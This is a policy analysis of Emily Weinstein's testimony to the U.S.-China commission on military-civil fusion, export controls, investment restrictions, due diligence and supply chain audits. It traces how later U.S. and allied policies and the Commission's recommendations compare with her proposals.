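Scissors thought Weinstein had contradicted herself. He asked why she wanted to turn the measures against Russia into a permanent regime if China is so different from Russia, and he called doing so "useless against the Chinese". Weinstein replied that even without a regime, the allies could align their military end-user rules and block sales to China's biggest state defense companies. She could also have said that she wanted to preserve the allies' new willingness to control unlisted goods, which they could use against China with different targets. That would have resolved the apparent contradiction but left doubt about whether the allies would agree on the targets.

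Commissioner Michael Wessel worried about how long all this would take and compared it to waiting for Godot. Weinstein answered that allies are more willing to join when they "have a say" than when Washington imposes its rules on them, but she admitted that some might do nothing unless Washington imposed them.

Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked whether the regime was meant for a crisis, such as an invasion of Taiwan, or for peacetime. Weinstein's aims on supply chains and human rights seemed to require immediate action. She said the regime's purpose was broader than Taiwan, but that the allies also needed the legal powers in place before a crisis. Friedberg later asked what the allies could credibly threaten that might change Beijing's decision to use force. Weinstein doubted any threat would be enough, but thought facing many countries, rather than the United States alone, would change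 Beijing's calculations somewhat.

Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler pressed Weinstein on whether trade with China would simply stop if the United States fought China over Taiwan. Weinstein said goods would still travel through Europe and Southeast Asia. When Fiedler said he was including the NATO allies, she said she had no good answer. Fiedler said the export control question "doesn't matter when the war starts", because war would force the two economies apart. Weinstein doubted that the United States had the political will for a complete break. Bonnie Glaser, another witness, expected trade to shrink to a trickle in an escalating war.

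Fiedler had the stronger argument about a war between the United States and China. Some trade might survive through third countries, but few governments would need a new regime to stop selling technology to an enemy. Export controls would matter more if China attacked Taiwan and the United States stayed out of the fighting, a case Fiedler also raised. They matter most before any war, when delaying China can still affect what its military has. The peacetime purpose Friedberg asked about is therefore the better reason for a regime, but it is also the one allies are least likely to agree on.

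Vaughan and Feng (2022) made that objection in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, two months after the hearing. COCOM's members had faced a clear Soviet threat, but commercial pressure still forced Washington to accept a shorter list of banned exports. China trades far more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did and poses less of a direct threat to many of them. Vaughan and Feng expected any successor to COCOM to have less support and weaker rules.

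### What happened to the idea

Later events have mostly supported them. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, and limited the work Americans could do for China's chip industry. It acted first and then sought allied support, the reverse of what Weinstein had recommended. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. In February 2023 Wolf presented the proposal for a new regime to the Senate banking committee, in testimony later excerpted as *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*.

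No such regime followed, but later policies resembled parts of the proposal. During 2024 several countries, including France, Britain and Canada, adopted their own controls on technologies such as quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. That September the Commerce Department waived license requirements for certain exports to countries with equivalent controls. According to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls, and the waiver covered 24 technologies. The waiver is close to the reward that Wolf and Weinstein had proposed. CSIS reported that experts considered a new body impractical for most governments, and that Europeans were wary of joining anything explicitly aimed at China.

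The old system, Wassenaar, also remains, with 42 members in February 2026, including Russia, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors, and ten more countries signed its declaration in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker. Pax Silica addresses one of Weinstein's four aims, supply chain resilience.

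Congress is considering a more forceful approach, the MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), the bill would give the administration 150 days to assess whether allies had matched U.S. restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' products. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in playing up the dispute, but the Dutch opposition is on the public record. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a article in the state-run Global Times that drew on Bloomberg and Reuters, reported that the bill would probably restrict the sale and servicing of an older type of ASML machine that China can still buy. The Dutch government was considering countermeasures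 with the European Union.

Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Weinstein told Wessel much the same in 2022. But she also conceded in that hearing that some allies may not act without pressure, which the bill's supporters can cite. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that attaching the bill to the annual U.S. defense authorization act had made it much more likely to pass.

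## The other recommendations and how the testimony was used

Besides the new export control regime, Weinstein made six recommendations, four in 2021 and two in 2022. Nearly all of them concerned what the U.S. government, universities and companies know about China and about their own supply chains. None would have banned a transaction. That followed from the principle she set out in 2021 that the United States should build up its own strengths and stop trying to cripple or change the Chinese system.

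### Weinstein and Picarsic on American money

Weinstein wrote that Beijing had repeatedly responded to outside pressure by making "surface-level changes" for a foreign audience and then carrying on with its own agenda. She also warned that a policy meant to cripple Chinese industry would look very different from one meant to make American industry more competitive, so the Biden administration had to choose its goal first. She favored the second, and suggested starting with apprenticeships and advanced manufacturing.

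In his written statement, Nathan Picarsic, another witness at the 2021 hearing, proposed starting by barring U.S. capital from the "fusing actors", the applied research organizations and systems integrators that turn civilian technology into military equipment. He also wanted Congress to debate whether China should keep its permanent normal trade relations with the United States, and he called for a multilateral regime like COCOM that would cover capital as well as technology. Weinstein proposed her own successor to COCOM more than a year later.

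One reason Picarsic gave was that American money could help pay for Chinese weapons. More interestingly, he also feared that Washington would be slower to defend itself because Americans with retirement savings in index funds gain when the Chinese companies in those funds do well. One Vanguard index fund held shares in Hikvision, a surveillance company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and in Lier Chemical, a pesticide maker whose controlling shareholder belongs to China's main nuclear weapons laboratory.

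Despite their different principles, both witnesses wanted more public information, better due diligence and joint action with allies, and Weinstein called the Trump administration's investment ban a promising first step. Her argument against pressure doesn't really answer Picarsic's proposal, because a country can stop funding a rival's military without expecting the rival to change. A better objection is that China can find the money elsewhere. *U.S.-China Financial Connectivity and Risks to U.S. National Security*, a section of the Commission's 2021 annual report, notes that Asian and European investors had bought discounted shares in blacklisted Chinese companies that January. An American ban is therefore a poor way to deprive these companies of capital, though it would still address Picarsic's worry about incentives.

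Policy has since moved in his direction. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and Congress wrote outbound investment controls into law that December. The Treasury rule mostly exempts publicly traded shares, so it does little about index funds. President Biden's order of June 2021 created a separate list of companies whose securities Americans may not buy.

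### A working group without a single definition

Weinstein's first recommendation was an interagency working group on military-civil fusion. The strategy kept changing and affected many departments, from those that issue visas to those that license exports, but she thought few officials outside the specialist offices understood it. The group would meet regularly and write quarterly reports for government employees, each with an unclassified summary for the public. The Department of Homeland Security had set up a China working group in 2020, but its mission was broader and Weinstein did not know whether it would survive the change of administration.

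The group was also her alternative to a single government-wide definition of military-civil fusion. The main objection is that separate definitions leave gaps. The Commission found that Anhui Sun Create, a radar maker, was on the Entity List, yet Americans could still buy its shares. Inspur, a cloud computing company, was on the investment blacklist but not subject to export controls. A group that only shares information could not fix such mismatches, although it might notice them.

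Congress had already defined part of the concept. The defense authorization act that became law in January 2021 required the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies operating in the United States, including any "military-civil fusion contributor". It set several tests for that label, such as affiliation with the ministry that runs the Seven Sons. President Trump's 2020 proclamation on student visas has a different definition, written for a different purpose. Weinstein preferred roughly this arrangement, but the Pentagon's definition now has greater consequences. The Pentagon's list had 134 companies in January 2025, including the internet company Tencent, and since June 2026 the law has barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies.

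Coordination has grown mainly in enforcement. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments formed the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to investigate illegal transfers of sensitive technology to China and other rivals. The strike force is useful, but Weinstein wanted a body that would keep officials across the government informed about how the Chinese system was changing.

### Due diligence and the Synopsys case

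Her second recommendation was a public collection of due diligence material on potential Chinese partners, because many universities and companies lacked the time or the Chinese-language skills to check them properly. Weinstein credited her CSET colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang with making the same case, along with the China Strategy Group, a panel convened by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

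Her own example counts against the proposal. According to China's education ministry, the American chip design company Synopsys had hosted a training session on advanced semiconductor design at the National University of Defense Technology. The university belongs to the PLA, and its name indicates that it does defense work. It had also been on the Entity List since 2015, so a search of a free U.S. government list would have found it.

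Weinstein acknowledged that some American institutions seemed willing to overlook such ties for financial gain, and that "no amount of due diligence materials" was likely to change their minds. She still thought the store would help distinguish those that had not known about the ties from those that had chosen to ignore them. This is a smaller benefit than preventing bad partnerships, but it matters legally because what a company knew can determine how severely it is punished.

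A later case involving the same university supports her admission. In July 2025 Cadence, one of Synopsys's main competitors, agreed to plead guilty to export violations and pay more than $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold chip design tools to the university under another name. Some employees already knew who the real customer was, so a better library would not have helped, though prosecutors could act.

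Universities are more likely to benefit, since many of their mistakes come from ignorance. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress ordered the creation of a clearinghouse on research security. In 2024 the National Science Foundation announced $67 million over five years for the SECURE program, led by the University of Washington, which gives universities shared information and tools for judging foreign partnerships. The program is the closest match to Weinstein's proposal, though it serves researchers much more than industry.

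### Chinese expertise for the stock market regulators

The third recommendation came closest to the hearing's subject. For years, Beijing had kept American inspectors from examining the audit records of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York. Weinstein wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, to stop relying on Beijing for information. With their own Chinese-speaking specialists, they could check companies' claims against Chinese sources and judge the companies' military ties.

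She supported this with a week-old ruling. On March 12, 2021, a federal court in Washington temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating Xiaomi, a smartphone maker, as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award that a state body had given its founder, and the judge found this evidence inadequate. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list in May. Luokung, a mapping and data company, won a similar ruling that month.

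Weinstein thought the ruling showed that the Pentagon needed help assessing Chinese companies. The Pentagon did need better evidence, but SEC specialists might not have supplied it, because the Pentagon made the designation under a different law. The Pentagon has done better in court under the newer statute. In 2025 the same court upheld its listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, the drone maker.

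Weinstein also warned that the U.S. government could lose information if Chinese companies were forced off American exchanges. It used their filings to learn about their ownership and business activities, and similar documents from companies listed in mainland China were hard to obtain. She feared that access to filings in Hong Kong was at risk too. The New York Stock Exchange had removed China's three big telecom companies that January, and five more state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced in August 2022 that they would leave. But these companies also had shares in Hong Kong and kept publishing reports there, so less information was lost than she feared. Other Chinese companies kept listing in New York, and the Commission counted 286 Chinese companies on the main American exchanges in March 2025.

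The outcome of the audit dispute was awkward for her wider principle. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. The act threatened to end trading in companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row. Weinstein called it promising but worried about its side effects. In August 2022 Beijing agreed to let inspectors in. The board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong that autumn and announced in December that it had obtained full access for the first time. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed.

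That work required language skills, but the threat of delisting had made it possible. This is good evidence that pressure can sometimes change Chinese behavior when the demand is narrow and the penalty is credible. Weinstein could reply that Beijing may stop cooperating at any time, and that regulators would then need their own sources again. Delisting remains an issue. In May 2025, the chairmen of two congressional committees asked the SEC to remove 25 Chinese companies from American exchanges, citing military ties.

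### Supply chain audits and chokepoints

Weinstein's fourth recommendation in 2021 overlaps heavily with her second in 2022. The 2021 recommendation called for better government audits of supply chains, with reporting guidelines for industry. It came from the China Strategy Group, which had proposed a new office for the job. Weinstein added that the office should have its own Chinese-language staff and should try to forecast Beijing's plans for important industries.

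By 2022 Weinstein had a clearer idea of why this was hard. Much of the information existed, she wrote, but companies kept it secret from competitors, data providers charged for it, and some of it was known to researchers but not written down. She proposed a Supply Chain Chokepoints Task Force that would collect data from industry and academia, remove the names, and combine the results for the government and, if possible, the public. The task force would look for Chinese weaknesses, as Ben Murphy had done using Chinese state media articles, and for American ones in areas such as lithium and medicines.

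The main problem is getting companies to cooperate. In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked chip companies and their customers for data on orders and inventories. Many replied, but the request alarmed Asian manufacturers, who did not want to expose their customers' secrets. Removing names may not help much in industries with only two or three suppliers, which are the ones that contain chokepoints. Publishing the results could also show China which American weaknesses to exploit, or which of its own to fix first.

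President Biden had ordered reviews of semiconductors, large batteries, critical minerals and medicines in February 2021, a month before Weinstein first testified, so she was joining an effort already under way. The Commerce Department opened a Supply Chain Center in 2023 to analyze risks across industries. In April 2025, under President Trump, the department began trade investigations into American dependence on imported semiconductors, medicines and critical minerals, though these are meant to support tariffs. That same month, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earth elements and magnets made with them, and some carmakers had to halt production within weeks. Weinstein was right that the U.S. government had to study American weaknesses as well as Chinese ones. But the dependence on Chinese rare earths had been public knowledge for more than a decade, and knowing about it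 was not enough to prevent the disruption.

### A science and technology center outside the intelligence agencies

Weinstein's last recommendation was to create a permanent center that would use unclassified sources to follow new technologies around the world. Much of what matters about foreign science appears in journals, patents, job advertisements and government notices, but intelligence agencies concentrate on secrets. She wanted Congress to put the center outside the intelligence community and give it steady funding. Agencies could add secret information to the center's unclassified work, and the center could cover American and foreign technology together, which intelligence agencies cannot easily do.

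Weinstein took the idea from a CSET proposal by Tarun Chhabra, William Hannas, Dewey Murdick and Anna Puglisi. Murdick, then CSET's director, had described it to the Senate intelligence committee in May 2022, and Chhabra was by then a senior technology official on the National Security Council. The idea had much better-placed advocates than Weinstein. They also had an institutional interest in it, because the new center would do much of what CSET was already doing on a larger scale.

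Independence would let the center publish its findings and work with universities, but it could also leave the center without readers. Officials already expect reports from intelligence agencies, while the center would have to build an audience. The CIA also has an open-source branch, and expanding it might be cheaper than creating a new center.

So far the government has mostly worked through existing agencies. The intelligence community published a strategy for open-source intelligence for 2024 to 2026, which the CIA helps lead. In 2023 senators from both parties proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis to compare American technology with that of rivals. This was much closer to Weinstein's plan, but that Congress ended without passing it. The National Science Foundation funded a one-year pilot in which a network of university researchers assessed critical technologies and reported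 in 2023. The pilot showed that academics could do some of this work outside the intelligence agencies, but it lacked the steady funding she considered essential.

### What the Commission took from her

The clearest record of the testimony's use is the finance section of the Commission's 2021 annual report, which cites Weinstein three times. In a footnote, the Commission credited her with describing military-civil fusion as a guiding vision that brings agencies, companies, research centers and investors together to develop dual-use technology. The paraphrase is fair but narrower than her own definition, which covered national development as a whole. The Commission also got her employer's name wrong in the footnote.

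The second citation changes her meaning. The Commission wrote that the blurring of defense and civilian industry made it hard to reach "a concise yet actionable definition" of companies of concern. Weinstein had used those words about military-civil fusion itself, when she argued that the government should not adopt a single definition. She did say elsewhere that military companies were difficult to identify, so the Commission's sentence is close to her view. But the Commission used it to complain that Washington had no comprehensive method for identifying such companies, and it wanted the government's blacklists aligned, whereas she had argued for letting departments differ.

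The third citation supports a claim that universities with defense ties are linked to defense companies. The example is the Northwestern Polytechnical University company in which an AVIC subsidiary once held 45 percent. The Commission said the university acquired a Xi'an-based firm, but in Weinstein's account the company was named for Shenzhen and the university already owned part of it.

None of the three citations supports any of her recommendations. Amanda Lee reported in the South China Morning Post that the Commission made 32 recommendations that year. Those in the finance section were much closer to Picarsic's approach. The Commission wanted Chinese entities sanctioned under one U.S. authority to be sanctioned automatically under the others, unless the government granted a waiver. It also proposed a Technology Transfer Review Group under the defense secretary, with the power to direct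 export controls. This interagency body would be far stronger than Weinstein's working group. For the SEC, the Commission recommended more disclosure by companies and regulation of the firms that design stock indexes, but not Chinese-speaking staff.

The Commission's 2022 recommendations look more like hers. It sent them to Congress on November 15, according to its *2022 Executive Summary*, about three and a half months after her second appearance. The first item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's Recommendations* (2022) proposes a new federally funded research center to translate Chinese open-source material and keep it in a public collection. This combines parts of her due diligence store and her technology center, but it would mainly translate and preserve documents, while she also wanted analysis. The Commission also asked for a public database of American import dependence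 by product and for government suppliers in critical sectors to disclose all their subcontractors or lose their contracts, whereas Weinstein had suggested only reporting guidelines.

Radio Free Asia's *Congress urged to streamline China conflict planning* led with the Commission's call for two new bodies, one to plan economic sanctions and one to manage supply chains. The sanctions committee would prepare for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and coordinate with other governments. Weinstein had made a similar argument, that allies should settle their export controls before a crisis. The supply chain office would include a mapping unit like her proposed chokepoints task force, but the unit would study American weaknesses, while she wanted to study China's as well.

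These similarities are weak evidence of influence. The list of recommendations gives no sources, and the idea for the mapping unit probably came from elsewhere. In *U.S. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and Resilience* (2022), the Commission wrote that its supply chain work drew on a hearing it had held in June, two months before Weinstein proposed the task force. The translation center was meant to replace the government's Open Source Center, which had closed in 2015, so the Commission had an obvious precedent apart from her testimony.

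Outside the Commission, the best-documented use of her ideas came from people who already shared them. Kevin Wolf, who had helped devise the export control regime, presented it to the Senate banking committee in 2023. The Wisconsin committee's draft report summarized what she told that committee in person, not her federal statements. Showing that she caused a policy would require more direct evidence, such as a bill's sponsor or an official naming her testimony as the reason for it. The Commission's most recent recommendations don't help show whether her testimony had an effect, because she now works on its staff and can influence them in that role.
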